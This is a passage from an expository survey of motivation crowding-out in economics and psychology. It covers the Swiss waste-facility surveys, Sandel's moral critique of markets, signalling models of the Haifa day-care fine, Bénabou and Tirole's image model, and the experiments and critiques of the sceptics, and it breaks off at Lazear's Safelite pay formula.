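The offer of compensation cut acceptance by about half among the 305 residents in that survey. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) also reports another survey of 206 residents, in which acceptance fell by a third, from 41.0 to 27.4 percent. The second result makes a fluke less likely, although both surveys used the same method.

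On the norm-based interpretation, residents who are not offered money consider whether their community should carry a burden for the whole country, and about half think it should. When parliament offers money, residents instead consider whether to sell their consent. Few find the deal attractive, and the thought of doing their part now has little influence on their decision.

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee describe the choice with a model. A resident picks the level of support S that makes

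p(S)[B − C + E] + D(E, S) − K(S)

as large as possible. Here p(S) is the chance that the facility goes ahead, B and C are the benefits and costs of living near it, E is the compensation, and K(S) is the cost to the resident of giving support. The remaining term, D(E, S), is the satisfaction of supporting the facility out of civic duty, which may depend on whether there is money involved.

Compensation, E, appears twice in the formula. Through the price effect, one more unit of E raises the gain from giving a little more support by p′(S), the amount by which that support increases the chance of the facility going ahead. Through the crowding effect, it also changes the satisfaction of giving a little more support by ∂²D/∂E∂S. Support falls if the crowding effect is negative and larger in magnitude than p′(S).

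For a single resident, p′(S) is tiny because one person's support hardly affects whether the facility goes ahead. Even a slight loss of civic satisfaction could therefore outweigh the price effect and make the payment lower support. A parent in Haifa, by contrast, paid NIS 10 for each late pickup whatever other parents did, so the price effect applied in full. It may therefore take much less crowding out to halve acceptance than to double lateness, even though halving acceptance looks like the stronger result.

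A common objection is that the survey answers were hypothetical. Nobody was paid or had to live with the facility because of what they said. Residents might have said yes to the unpaid question to appear public-spirited and no to the paid one to avoid appearing greedy, but voted differently in a real referendum. They might also have refused in the hope of a better offer, but in that case they should have been more willing to accept larger sums, and the size of the offer made no significant difference.

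That lack of response to the amount also fits poorly with the idea that residents had come to see a duty as a sale. People who think about money instead of duty should care how much they are offered. Residents who refused whatever the amount may instead have seen the offer as a bribe and felt a duty to reject it. Acceptance would drop in either case, so the survey is better evidence that compensation can reduce support than that it turns a civic duty into a commodity.

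Unlike the Swiss survey, a 1980 survey of rural Wisconsin residents provided limited evidence that incentives may increase local support for a nuclear waste facility and reduce opposition to it, according to *Incentives and the Siting of Radioactive Waste Facilities*. Both surveys recorded stated answers, so the Wisconsin results are no more reliable than the Swiss ones. The results may differ because Swiss residents felt more of a civic duty to accept a facility. Where people feel little duty to begin with, compensation has little to crowd out and works as an ordinary price.

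### Sandel on goods that a price can change

The political philosopher Michael Sandel (2013) uses the day-care study in a broader argument about markets. He argues that paying for friendship destroys what the buyer wanted, because a hired friend is not a real friend. A bought kidney works as well as a donated one, so anyone who opposes a market in kidneys needs a different reason. Most of the cases that interest him lie between these two, because money can buy the thing but people may value it differently once it is for sale.

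Economics textbooks usually assume that putting a price on something does not change its meaning. Sandel accepts this for material goods, since a television works equally well whether it was bought or received as a gift, but he doubts it for teaching, voting and raising children. If he is right, paying people to do these things gives them a new reason but also changes the reasons they already had, so the separability assumption that Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe fails.

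Sandel distinguishes a fine, which expresses moral disapproval, from a fee, which is a price. Littering in the Grand Canyon is wrong as well as costly to clean up. A rich hiker misunderstands the fine if he decides that tossing away a beer can is worth $100. In Sandel's view, the parents in Haifa made the same mistake. They had felt guilty about being late, then started treating the fine as a fee that paid the teacher to work longer.

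This goes further than the study, which did not measure guilt. The teachers received none of the money, but the notice did not state who would keep it, so parents may have believed that they were compensating the teacher. Applied to Sandel's distinction, the study suggests that calling a charge a fine may not be enough to make people treat it as one. The size of the charge may matter too. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough charge would reduce lateness, but it could work purely as a price, with parents arriving on time to save money and feeling no more obliged to the teacher than before.

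Sandel's moral objection to some markets is that they corrupt the goods sold in them. To corrupt a good, in his sense, is to treat it by "a lower mode of valuation than is appropriate to it". His example is seats at United States congressional hearings, which are free to whoever queues for them. Lobbyists pay companies to hire people, some of them homeless, to stand in line in their place. Congress could make this service affordable to ordinary citizens by taxing the lobbyists and giving everyone else vouchers for it. Sandel thinks something would still be wrong, because access to Congress belongs to people as equal citizens, and those who buy and sell places in line treat it as a product.

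Sandel (1998) had separated these objections in a similar way in the lectures *What Money Can't Buy*. A poor peasant who sells a kidney to feed his family has not chosen freely, and a fairer distribution of wealth would remove that problem. If selling part of the body is degrading in itself, it remains wrong even when the seller is rich. Titmuss's case against paid blood includes both complaints. He objected that the American system moved blood from the poor to the rich, and that it replaced a gift between strangers with a trade. Only the second objection would still apply in a country without poverty.

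### The moral claim and the behavioural claim

The claim that a payment crowds out motivation is about what people do and why, so researchers can test it by counting late pickups or units of blood. Those counts cannot settle whether a market corrupts a good, because that depends on how people ought to value the good.

Either claim can be true without the other. If the fine in Haifa had halved lateness because parents wanted to save NIS 10, there would have been no net reversal. Sandel could still object if parents who used to come on time out of consideration for the teacher now did so to save money. If lateness had instead doubled, and the fines had paid for an extra teacher who was glad of the hours, the old norm would have gone, but it is not obvious that anything morally important would have been lost. Sandel himself says that if the aim was to cover the cost of lateness, the payments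 were arguably a success.

Sandel's own examples often combine the claims. One is a proposal to give each country a quota of refugees and let countries pay one another to take them. He argues that the trade would encourage everyone involved to see refugees as burdens or as sources of revenue. This is a prediction about attitudes, and he offers no data for it. He also judges this view of refugees degrading, a moral claim that would need defending even if the prediction were correct. He allows that someone could agree with both points and still support the scheme because it would rescue more people.

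The philosopher Debra Satz challenges both claims in Boston Review's *The Egalitarian Intuition*. She argues that a price need not change how people value a good, since a religious person can buy or sell a bible without thinking that the price measures its worth. Markets also let people trade when they disagree about what a thing means. Even where selling something is a poor way to value it, as with a purchased wedding toast, she doubts that this is a reason to forbid the sale. Sandel had already accepted part of this in 1998, when he said that whether a sale is objectionable and whether the law should ban it are separate questions.

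The example of the bible suggests a limit to the behavioural claim. A believer has religious reasons for valuing a bible, and its price doesn't affect them. The parents in Haifa, by contrast, had only a vague understanding with the teachers, and the contract did not mention lateness. A charge may be more likely to change what people think they owe when they were already unsure of it. *What's the good of the market?* (Besley, 2013) reviews Sandel's main arguments and separately discusses economic research on whether markets change values.

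The moral claim also has difficulties, which Sandel sets out. It must be argued separately for each good, because what is wrong with selling a child differs from what is wrong with selling a vote. It also needs a standard for the proper way to value a good. If the standard is whatever a society currently believes, then a society that comes to accept a market has no grounds for objecting to it. If the standard is the true purpose of a practice, someone has to show that practices have fixed purposes. Sandel tries to avoid both problems by comparing cases and revising his judgements as he goes, and a result from a day-care centre could not replace that reasoning.

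He uses a story from Oxford in the 1970s to show how hard it is to translate values into money. St Anne's, then a women's college, had a rule against male guests staying overnight. Older faculty members wanted to keep the rule on moral grounds but were embarrassed to say so, and argued instead that guests would use hot water and wear out the mattresses. The college compromised by allowing each student three overnight guests a week, at 50 pence a night. A newspaper headline soon mocked the charge, and before long the college dropped both the charge and the rule. The sequence resembles events in Haifa, where the old restraint did not return when the fine ended. But attitudes to overnight guests were already changing, and the college might well have dropped the rule even without the charge.

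Sandel also claims that benevolence grows with practice and that public spirit may "atrophy with disuse" (quoted in The Wilson Quarterly, 2014). He quotes and rejects the view of an economist who regards altruism as a scarce resource, to be saved for families, friends and problems that markets cannot solve. On the economist's view, paying people for their other duties is sensible because it leaves more goodwill for where it is needed. If Sandel is right, a payment for one duty could slowly weaken others that nobody has priced. This claim is much harder to test, because researchers would have to follow the same people for years and across several duties, whereas the Haifa researchers counted one kind of behaviour for 20 weeks.

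## The view that incentives reveal information

The Haifa parents who began to come late after the fine may only have learned something about the owner, without changing their minds about what they owed the teachers. Gneezy and Rustichini offer this explanation alongside their account of norms. It assumes that parents are selfish and rational throughout, and that the fine changes their beliefs but not their tastes.

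The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole apply the same approach to rewards. An employer who offers a bonus may know that the job is unpleasant, and the worker can guess this from the offer. A person who is paid to give blood can no longer prove their generosity by donating. In both cases the incentive changes beliefs as well as payoffs, and the change in beliefs can partly or fully offset the price effect.

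### What the fine revealed about the owner

An incomplete contract leaves some consequences unstated, so people must guess them. Because the Haifa contract did not mention lateness, parents could suppose that the centre would overlook an occasional delay, but that too many would bring some unspecified and possibly serious response. The notice about the NIS 10 fine then gave them reason to believe that a fine was the worst that could happen.

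This explanation requires the contract to be incomplete. If parents had always known the price of lateness, first nothing and then NIS 10, they would have faced only a price increase, which would have given them no reason to come late more often.

Gneezy and Rustichini model the idea as a game between an owner and a group of parents. The owner is either severe or mild, with equal probability, and the parents don't know which. A severe owner can exclude a child from the centre, while a mild one can do no more than charge a fine. Either can also do nothing. The game has no fixed end. In each period the owner acts first, and then the parents choose how late to be.

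A parent gains v from each unit of lateness, minus the fine f if there is one, and the model assumes v is larger than f. Lateness imposes a cost on the owner, which any fine she collects partly offsets. She also pays a fixed cost to introduce a fine or exclude a child. Exclusion ends the game and causes the parents a large loss.

In the model's equilibrium, parents keep their lateness at a level d*, just low enough that neither type of owner finds acting worth the fixed cost. The owner does nothing, so parents never discover her type. If a parent went above d*, a severe owner would exclude the child, because otherwise parents would conclude that she was mild and come as late as they liked. A mild owner can't exclude anyone, and parents would learn that she was mild whatever she did, so she might as well collect the fine. A parent considering going above d* therefore faces an even chance of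 exclusion.

In an invented example, a late pickup is worth NIS 15 to a parent who now comes late once a week and would like to do so four times. Going up to four would bring the parent an extra NIS 45 in the first week. If the owner is mild and then starts charging NIS 10 per late pickup, the parent will gain NIS 5 on each of four, or NIS 20 a week. That is NIS 5 a week more than now, or NIS 195 over the other 39 weeks of a 40-week year. If the owner is severe, the parent loses the place, which costs, say, NIS 1,000. If the owner is equally likely to be mild or severe, the expected gain is 45 + 195/2, or about NIS 143, and the expected loss is NIS 500, so the parent keeps to one late pickup a week.

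Now the owner announces an unprovoked fine. The parent concludes that the owner is mild and stops worrying about exclusion. One late pickup a week is now worth NIS 5 and four are worth NIS 20, so the parent comes late four times. The parent is better off than before (NIS 20 a week instead of NIS 15), because knowing that nothing worse will happen is worth more than the fines cost. When the fine ends, the parent still believes that the owner is mild, and four late pickups a week are then worth NIS 60.

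The model thus predicts that lateness is low at first, rises when the owner introduces a fine, and stays high when she withdraws it. Gneezy and Rustichini write that these predictions "perfectly match our data". But they built the model, like the three norms, to fit this pattern, so the match does not test the model.

The model also gives the owner no reason to introduce a fine while parents keep to d*. In Haifa, as Gneezy and Rustichini point out, the researchers decided on the fine. Parents could not know this, since the notice came from the manager and mentioned the approval of the authority for private day-care centres. They could reasonably have concluded from the fine that the owner was mild, but it was not evidence of mildness, because the researchers had picked the six centres at random.

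The weekly counts fit the game only roughly. In the game, a fine reveals a mild owner at once, so lateness should have jumped in the first week, but it climbed over about a month. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents tested the centre's reaction gradually, which would mean the notice alone had not convinced them. Every parent in the game also chooses the maximum delay, whereas most of the Haifa parents still came on time. Allowing v to differ between parents and from day to day would explain this. But some delays would then be worth more than nothing and less than NIS 10, and parents should have added these when the fine ended. Lateness hardly rose then, which is also a problem for the norm account.

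Parents' behavior after the fine ended is easier to explain. By then, they had seen three months of fines and a great deal of lateness without hearing that anyone had lost a place. This was evidence that the owner was lenient, regardless of who had thought of the fine. It therefore still counted even though hearing that the fine had been a trial may have made parents doubt that it reflected the owner's character.

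Gneezy and Rustichini briefly raise another possibility, which does not depend on the owner's type. If one parent is already late, a teacher has to stay anyway, and a second late parent adds almost no burden. A centre could therefore settle into a stable pattern where almost everyone is punctual, because a lone latecomer causes real trouble, or one where many parents are late, because each adds little. The fine may have moved the centres from the punctual pattern to the late one, and removing it would not move them back.

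The game between owner and parents contains no crowding out in the strict sense. The fine increases lateness, as in a net reversal, because parents lose their fear of exclusion. They do not lose enjoyment or a sense of duty, since the model includes neither. If this explanation is right, the day-care study shows that a weak penalty can undermine a stronger unspoken one, and it provides no evidence about norm-based motivation.

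### What a bonus reveals about a job

Bénabou and Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, consider someone who is deciding whether to take on a task without knowing how unpleasant it will be. The person offering a reward for it knows more. A teacher knows how hard a subject is, and an employer has watched many people do the job. A new worker has only a private impression, based on what friends have said or on the first few days.

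The worker makes the effort if

θ(V + b) ≥ E(c | σ, b).

Here θ is the chance of success, V is what success is worth to the worker, and b is the employer's bonus for success. The right side is the worker's best estimate of c, the cost of the effort, given the private impression σ and the size of the bonus. A larger bonus raises the left side by making the job pay better, which is the price effect, but it may also raise the right side by making the worker think the job is more unpleasant.

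A bonus is bad news only if employers offer larger bonuses for worse jobs. In the model they do, because an employer who knows that a job is unpleasant expects the worker to have picked up some hint of this, and adds money in case the worker would otherwise refuse. An employer with a pleasant job can rely on the worker's good impression and save the money. Bénabou and Tirole call this the trust effect, because a low bonus shows confidence that the worker will want to do the job anyway.

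Suppose a child expects to gain 10 from reading a book and thinks the effort will cost 8, so reading is worth 2. A parent then offers 5. If the child's estimate of the cost stayed at 8, reading would now be worth 7. But the child takes the offer as a sign that the book is not good and raises the estimated cost to 12, so reading is worth 10 + 5 − 12 = 3. The payment of 5 has raised the child's willingness to read by only 1. If the parent stops paying and the estimated cost stays at 12, reading is worth −2, and the child will not read the next book.

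In this model a reward has a weak effect while it lasts and a harmful one after it ends. It can't reduce effort overall while it is in force, because an employer who could get more effort with a smaller bonus would offer the smaller one. The model therefore fits Deci's puzzle experiments but not the Haifa study, where lateness rose while the fine was in force.

Bénabou and Tirole describe an exception for penalties that people can sometimes escape. A teenager whose parents threaten to punish smoking may conclude from their concern that smoking must be tempting. The threat still deters the teenager at home, but at a friend's house, where the parents can't find out, the teenager still believes smoking is tempting and has no punishment to fear. The teenager is then more likely to try it than if the parents had made no threat.

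A bonus may keep affecting people's estimate of a task even though they could learn what the task is like by doing it. Bénabou and Tirole argue that a discouraged person may never start. Someone may also apply what they inferred from the bonus to a related task, as when a payment for maths homework puts a child off physics. And doing the task may not show whether the inference was right. A pupil who reads the payment as a sign that studying seldom brings benefits could take years to find out whether that is true.

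The model also shows how rewards could seem harmful when they are not. Employers offer the largest bonuses where they expect the least effort, so large bonuses will tend to coincide with poor work, even if every bonus increased effort. Only an experiment, or something close to one, can separate the effect of a reward from the reason for offering it.

But random assignment also breaks the link on which the worker's inference depends. Lepper, Greene and Nisbett chose at random which nursery-school children would expect a certificate, so the offer told the children nothing about drawing. To reason like the worker in the model, a child would have had to assume, wrongly, that the adults had a reason for offering it, and it is doubtful that four-year-olds think this way. The model does explain why a surprise certificate did no harm, since a certificate announced only after the drawing is done can't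 be an attempt to persuade anyone to draw.

A reward is bad news for the recipient only if two conditions hold. The person offering it must know something the recipient doesn't, which is more likely in a school or a new occupation than in a standard job. The person offering it must also be more inclined to do so when the task is dull or the recipient is not very capable. If a firm gives more independence to the employees it thinks most capable, getting more independence is good news, and motivation rises. Crowding out and crowding in can therefore come from the same kind of reasoning about the employer's motives.

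### What payment hides about a good deed

Volunteers and blood donors usually know what they are being asked to do, so Bénabou and Tirole think the 2003 model does not apply to them. For such cases, they built a model in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006) around image motivation, the wish to be seen, by others or by oneself, as a good person. They note that typically fewer than 1 percent of charitable donations are anonymous. They also cite Patricia Funk's finding that postal voting did not raise overall turnout in Switzerland and lowered it in small communes. Postal voting made it easier to vote but hid who had done their civic duty, and being seen to do it matters most where neighbours know each other.

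In the model, a person chooses how much to give, a, so as to make

(va + vy·y)·a − C(a) + μa·E(va | a, y) − μy·E(vy | a, y)

as large as possible. The symbols have the following meanings:

- a is the amount given, in hours, money or blood, and C(a) is what it costs the giver.
- y is the reward for each unit given.
- va is how much the person values giving for its own sake, which may come from enjoyment or from a sense of duty.
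- vy is how much the person values money.
- E(va | a, y) is how generous observers judge the person to be after seeing both the gift and the reward.
- E(vy | a, y) is how greedy they judge the person to be.
- μa and μy are how much the person cares about looking generous and about not looking greedy. Both are larger when more people are watching.

Nobody can directly observe how generous a person is (va) or how much they care about money (vy). In the simple version, where everyone cares equally about image, people who give more when there is no reward must be more generous. When there is a reward, they may instead care more about money. Observers therefore take a large gift as weaker evidence of generosity, and giving does less for a person's image, even though va has not changed.

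This is the overjustification effect that Lepper, Greene and Nisbett described, applied to an observer's judgment of someone's motives. The observer can also be the person who acted, looking back later. People remember what they did better than why they did it, so someone who once gave blood for money may later be unsure whether they did it out of kindness.

Bénabou and Tirole assume that the cost of giving is k·a²/2 and that va and vy follow bell-shaped distributions with standard deviations σa and σy. If generosity and the desire for money are unrelated, and nobody minds looking greedy (μy = 0), each person gives

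a = (va + vy·y)/k + μa·ρ(y), where ρ(y) = 1/(1 + y²σy²/σa²).

The fraction ρ(y) is the share of the variation in giving that comes from differences in generosity. It equals 1 when there is no reward and shrinks toward 0 as the reward grows.

For one of their graphs, Bénabou and Tirole, in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, set k to 1, the average va to 4, the average vy to 3, σy/σa to 0.2 and μa to 44. Average giving is then 4 + 3y + 44/(1 + 0.04y²), which gives the following results:

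| Reward per unit (y) | Giving for its own sake | Giving for the money | Giving for image | Average giving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 44.0 | 48.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 42.3 | 49.3 |
| 5 | 4 | 15 | 22.0 | 41.0 |
| 7 | 4 | 21 | 14.9 | 39.9 |
| 10 | 4 | 30 | 8.8 | 42.8 |
| 15 | 4 | 45 | 4.4 | 53.4 |

A reward of 5 per unit reduces average giving from 48 to 41. At that level, half the variation in giving comes from differences in generosity and half from differences in the desire for money, so giving does half as much for a person's image as it would without a reward. The weaker image benefit lowers average giving by 22, while the money raises it by 15. A charity would have to pay almost 13 per unit to bring average giving back to 48.

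The reward also changes who gives. At y = 5, people whose vy is below 4.4 give less than before, and people whose vy is above 4.4 give more. Those who cut back care less about money, however generous they are. An organisation's total contributions could therefore stay roughly the same while people who regularly gave without pay gradually stop and people who care more about money replace them.

A net reversal requires people to care a great deal about their image. With the other values in the example unchanged, a payment can bring average giving below its unpaid level only if μa is above 30. Bénabou and Tirole chose their numbers to illustrate the effect and did not estimate them from data, so the example shows only that a reversal is possible.

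A very small reward does no harm in this example, because observers hardly revise their opinion of people who accept it. The result changes if people dislike looking greedy and observers are much less certain how greedy people are than how generous they are. In another graph in the paper, both image concerns are slight (μa = μy = 1), but people differ three times as much in their desire for money as in their generosity. A reward of 0.2 then cuts average giving from 4 to about 2.6. In an experiment, such a sharp fall at such a small reward would look like categorical crowding out, even though the formula is continuous at zero.

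### Experiments on distrust

Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested how people respond when someone restricts their choices. Each agent started with 120 points and was paired with a principal who had none. Each point the agent gave up was worth two to the principal. The principal could either let the agent give any amount or require a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the condition. A purely selfish agent would give nothing when free and exactly the minimum when controlled, so control would never reduce what the principal received from such an agent.

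With a minimum of 5, free agents gave 25.1 points on average and controlled agents gave 12.2. With a minimum of 10, the averages were 23.0 and 17.5. Only the highest minimum, 20, benefited the principal, with averages of 17.4 for free agents and 25.4 for controlled ones. Most agents gave less when the principal controlled them, but a minimum of 20 made selfish agents give enough extra to offset this. Most of those who reacted badly to control said they took it as a sign of distrust.

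These results support the idea that people react to what an incentive reveals, but they don't fit the 2003 model closely. The agents knew exactly what each point was worth, so they could learn nothing about the task from a minimum. They could only learn the principal's opinion of them, and a selfish agent has no reason to care about that. The result requires agents who, unlike the selfish parents in Gneezy and Rustichini's account, want the principal to think well of them or want to reward trust and punish distrust.

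The size of the effect is also in doubt. Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated the low and medium conditions three times, with 364 subjects from student pools. Their results "largely conflict" with the original ones. Control did have hidden costs, but these were mostly small, and the pairs ended up in low-trust relationships. The three samples differed in their demographics. The effects of control also differed in other experiments that varied the situation. In one of those, the hidden cost disappeared when the minimum bound both players, which would make sense if agents object more to being singled out by the principal than to the limit itself.

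### Experiments on image

The image model predicts that payment should work less well in public than in private, because payment makes an act look less generous, which matters less when nobody sees it. Dan Ariely, Anat Bracha and Stephan Meier tested this in *Doing Good or Doing Well?* (2009). Participants repeatedly pressed two keys on a keyboard, and the more they pressed, the more the researchers gave to a charity. Some also earned money for themselves. Some worked privately, while others knew that they would have to tell the other participants how they had done.

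Among people who earned nothing for themselves, those who expected to report their results worked harder, which is evidence of image motivation. Payment increased effort in private but not in public. The model predicts this weaker response in public, though payment did not clearly reduce effort there. A simpler explanation, which involves no loss of image, is that people who already type fast in front of others have little room to speed up.

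Bénabou and Tirole find support in an experiment on blood donation by Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson, with 238 subjects. Offering about $7 cut the share of women willing to join a donor programme from 52 to 30 percent, and letting them give the money to charity raised it back to 53 percent. The offer of money did not significantly change men's willingness. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that appearing caring, to others and to themselves, matters more to women than to men. Greater generosity among women would explain why more of them volunteered without pay, but not why payment put them off.

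But the experiment did not measure how much participants cared about their image, and the norm view can explain the same results. On that view, payment turned a gift into a sale, and the charity option turned it back into a gift. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to vary who could see the donor's choice, as Ariely and his colleagues did with the key-pressing task.

### Where the information view and the norm view disagree

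The two views differ most clearly when an outsider imposes the fine. Suppose the city of Haifa had ordered every day-care centre to charge NIS 10, and parents knew that the owners had no say. Parents could not then infer from the fine whether an owner was mild, so in Gneezy and Rustichini's game it should not increase lateness. On the norm view, late care would still have a price, and parents should feel free to buy it. The city would have to keep the money, because an owner who kept it would mind lateness less, and selfish parents could safely come late more often for that reason alone.

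Another test is to announce the fine together with a more severe sanction, as a French municipality did when it fined late parents and kept the power to exclude their children. Parents who still fear exclusion have not learned that a fine is the worst that can happen, so on the information view they have no reason to come late more often. On the norm view, the fine would still ease their guilt, so lateness could rise despite the threat, at least among parents who come late too rarely to risk exclusion. If lateness fell, the result would be harder to interpret, because the threat might have deterred even parents who felt no guilt.

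A change of owner after the fine ended would distinguish between the two views. Selfish parents would not know whether the new owner is mild, so they should become careful about being late again. Parents who have come to see late care as something they buy would have no such reason to change. In Haifa, the owners apparently stayed the same.

Researchers could tell participants that a coin toss had decided who would get a reward. A worker who knows this can't infer from the reward that the job is dull or that the employer distrusts them, so the crowding out in the 2003 model should disappear. The crowding out in the image model should remain, since observers still can't tell whether a paid volunteer came for the money. It should also remain on the norm view, which attributes crowding out to the payment itself, however it was assigned.

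The two views overlap when an incentive gives people information about a norm. A parent may be unsure how much other people mind lateness, and a fine of NIS 10 could suggest that they don't mind it much. The parent would then feel less obliged to be punctual.

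## The view that incentives usually work as intended

Economists generally expect people to do more of something when they are paid for it and less when they are charged for it, and behaviourists expect rewards and punishments to work in much the same way. Both can accept that a payment or a fine sometimes backfires, but they doubt that this happens often, and they think ordinary causes explain many of the reported cases. Arrow argued along these lines against Titmuss in 1972, and within a few years behaviourists made a similar case against Deci.

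### Arrow's reply to Titmuss

Titmuss wrote that a market in blood leaves donors "coerced and constrained" and no longer free to give. Arrow answered, in passages that Singer quotes, that a market only adds the option of selling blood, and that people who want to give it for nothing can still do so. Arrow also asked for at least some theory of why a market would make donors less altruistic.

Suppose a man would rather give blood unpaid than not give, and a blood bank then offers $20. He can keep giving or he can sell, and either way a patient gets his blood. Someone who used to stay at home may now come in for the money. The supply of blood therefore can't fall, provided the offer doesn't change anyone's preference between giving unpaid and staying at home. This condition is the separability assumption again, and Titmuss denied it.

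Singer concedes that donors remain free to give when blood is also sold, and that Titmuss's talk of competing freedoms was misleading. But he argues that a market changes what giving means. In Britain nobody could buy a pint of blood, so every patient depended on the goodwill of strangers. A young machine operator told Titmuss's researchers that you can't get blood from supermarkets, so people have to come forward themselves. Once hospitals can buy blood, this is no longer true. She might then stop donating because she expects patients to get blood without her, even if she cares about them as much as ever. Donations would then fall without any loss of altruism.

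As evidence, Singer cites Titmuss's figures. Donations in England and Wales rose by 31 percent between 1961 and 1967. Over the same years, American blood banks that relied mainly on unpaid donors collected fewer units. This is better evidence than the volunteers' shrinking share of the total. But causation could run the other way. Solow, in *Blood and Thunder*, a 1971 review of Titmuss's book, guesses that Americans began to buy blood because volunteers were not giving enough.

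Solow also found cases in the book that fit Titmuss's argument badly. Seattle apparently bought some of its blood from derelicts, yet less than 2 percent of its blood went out of date. Sweden paid for all its blood, and Titmuss did not examine how well its system worked. The British supply was also less secure than Titmuss claimed. In a small survey by Cooper and Culyer, 36 percent of the surgeons who replied had sometimes postponed operations for lack of blood. Solow adds that when he failed to turn up at the local blood drive, it had never crossed his mind that a blood market existed. This is weaker evidence, since Titmuss's claim was about people who would have given if there were no market.

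Arrow also preferred prices because he thought altruism was scarce and did not want society to use it up "recklessly". Singer replied, as Sandel later did, that altruism grows with use. He cited an experiment in which drivers were more likely to help a woman with a broken-down car if they had just passed a man helping someone else. The experiment supports the idea that people copy generosity, but it did not involve payment, so it does not show whether a market would make them less generous.

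### The behaviourists' explanations

Behaviourists accept that Deci's students spent less time on the puzzles after the payment stopped, but question whether the students had lost interest. Another possible explanation is satiation. The students had worked on the puzzles for longer while the money was on offer, and people who have done a lot of something often want a change.

Satiation cannot explain the nursery-school result, since days had passed and the children with surprise certificates had done the same drawing. Gneezy and Rustichini (1998), in *Pay Enough*, ask whether the paid students in the puzzle experiments would also have avoided a completely different puzzle. The answer would help test satiation there too, because students who were only tired of the old puzzle should have been attracted to a new one.

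A second possibility is contrast, the disappointment of doing for nothing what one used to be paid for. Deci's 1972 experiment is partial evidence against this, because students he paid for turning up kept their interest after the pay stopped. A behaviourist can reply that these students had never been paid for solving puzzles, so they had no reason to be disappointed by unpaid ones. Contrast therefore remains a serious alternative to Deci's explanation.

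Ending reinforcement could also reduce the behaviour, which behaviourists call extinction. But extinction explains only a return to the earlier level. To explain why paid students end up doing less of the activity than people who were never rewarded, a behaviourist has to add satiation or contrast.

The behaviourists' broadest complaint is that a single reward can't support conclusions about the long run. Gneezy and Rustichini report that Reiss and Sushinsky raised this objection in 1975. In conditioning theory, a neutral or mildly unpleasant activity can become pleasant in itself after many rewards, and one certificate is not enough for this to happen. Deci's newspaper experiment lasted longer, but it compared only two teams.

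The argument later turned to how rewards affect people's sense of autonomy. In 1999 Robert Eisenberger, David Pierce and Judy Cameron pooled results on self-determination and argued that these discredited cognitive evaluation theory. Deci, Ryan and Koestner (1999), in *The undermining effect is a reality after all*, replied that they had confused locus of control with locus of causality. Locus of control is whether people believe that what they get depends on what they do. Locus of causality is whether they feel that their actions come from themselves or from outside pressure. A worker paid by the piece knows how to earn more, so her locus of control is internal, but she may still feel pressured by the money. Evidence that rewards give people control over their earnings therefore doesn't show that they feel autonomous.

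Deci and colleagues accepted one new finding from their critics, which was based on six studies. When people expect someone to judge their work by high standards, they are more interested in it afterwards if they receive a reward than if they don't. This matters for schools and workplaces, where work is routinely judged this way and the realistic alternative to a reward is often judgement without one.

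The behaviourists Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001) argue in *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation* that rewards in general do no harm and that they increase interest in dull tasks. But they too concede that a reward can reduce interest in an enjoyable task if it is tangible, expected, and only loosely tied to how well people do. The nursery-school certificate met all these conditions. Both sides therefore agree that the effect exists, but they disagree, in rival meta-analyses, about how common it is.

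### A tiny payment and a larger one

Gneezy and Rustichini's *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000) contains evidence that both sides can cite. It reports the experiment mentioned earlier, in which 160 students at the University of Haifa took a 50-question IQ test in four groups of 40. The smallest payment, NIS 0.10, was worth less than 3 US cents.

| Promised for each correct answer | Average number correct | Students with fewer than 16 correct | Average among the other students |
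|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.4 | 6 | 33.1 |
| NIS 0.10 | 23.1 | 11 | 30.7 |
| NIS 1 | 34.7 | 0 | 34.7 |
| NIS 3 | 34.1 | 0 | 34.1 |

Researchers who believe in crowding out cite the fall from 28.4 to 23.1, while sceptics cite the rise to 34.7 when the payment was ten times larger. The sceptics conclude that crowding out is a risk only when payments are trivial, and that managers can avoid it by paying enough.

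The statistical evidence is stronger for the sceptics' half of the result. If payment made no difference, a gap as large as the one between NIS 0.10 and NIS 1 would occur by chance about 4 times in 10,000. For the gap between no payment and NIS 0.10, the chance is about 9 in 100, which is significant only at the lenient 10 percent level that Gneezy and Rustichini use. The evidence that NIS 1 worked better than no payment is only slightly stronger, at about 7 in 100. Scores also varied widely within each group. According to a reanalysis quoted on Decision Science News, the typical student promised NIS 1 outscored the typical student promised NIS 0.10 by 13 answers, which was also the distance between the first and third quartiles of the NIS 1 group.

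Most of the effect came from students who barely tried. Six of the students offered no extra payment got fewer than 16 answers right, compared with 11 of those offered NIS 0.10. If only six students in the NIS 0.10 group had given up, the averages would have differed by about 2 answers instead of 5.3. The difference is no longer significant when the students who scored below 16 are excluded. The small payment may still have done harm by making some students give up.

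A second experiment used a task with more moral weight. Pairs of high-school students collected for charity door to door, as Israeli students do on several days a year. Thirty pairs heard only about the importance of the cause, and collected NIS 239 on average. Another 30 were also promised 1 percent of what they raised, and collected NIS 154. The last 30 were promised 10 percent, and collected NIS 219. Nine pairs in the 1 percent group brought back nothing, compared with three of the unpaid pairs and two in the 10 percent group.

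This result supports the sceptics less. The larger payment again did better than the tiny one, but no better than paying nothing. The unpaid pairs might have collected even more if they had carried more receipts. Each pair had receipts for only NIS 500, and five of the unpaid pairs used all of theirs, compared with three in the 10 percent group and one in the 1 percent group. The advice to "pay enough" therefore fits the test better than the charity collection, where even 10 percent was apparently not enough.

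Gneezy and Rustichini also tested whether people anticipate that a small payment can lower performance. They offered 53 other students NIS 1 for each correct answer by a test-taker, and let them choose whether to give the test-taker NIS 0.10 of it as an incentive. Forty-six chose to pay, which suggests that the belief that any payment helps is widespread. On the averages above, they could expect to keep about NIS 20.8 (23.1 × 0.90), compared with NIS 28.4 if they had paid nothing.

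### Piece rates at Safelite

The sceptics' best workplace evidence comes from Safelite, an American company that fits car windscreens. In 1994 and 1995, after a change of management, it gradually moved its workers from hourly wages to piece rates, which pay for each unit of work. In *Performance Pay and Productivity*, Lazear (1996) used the company's records to measure the effects of the switch.

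Workers did not have to gamble on the new scheme, because Safelite guaranteed them roughly their old wage. Lazear writes the pay as

pay = the larger of W and (b·e − K),

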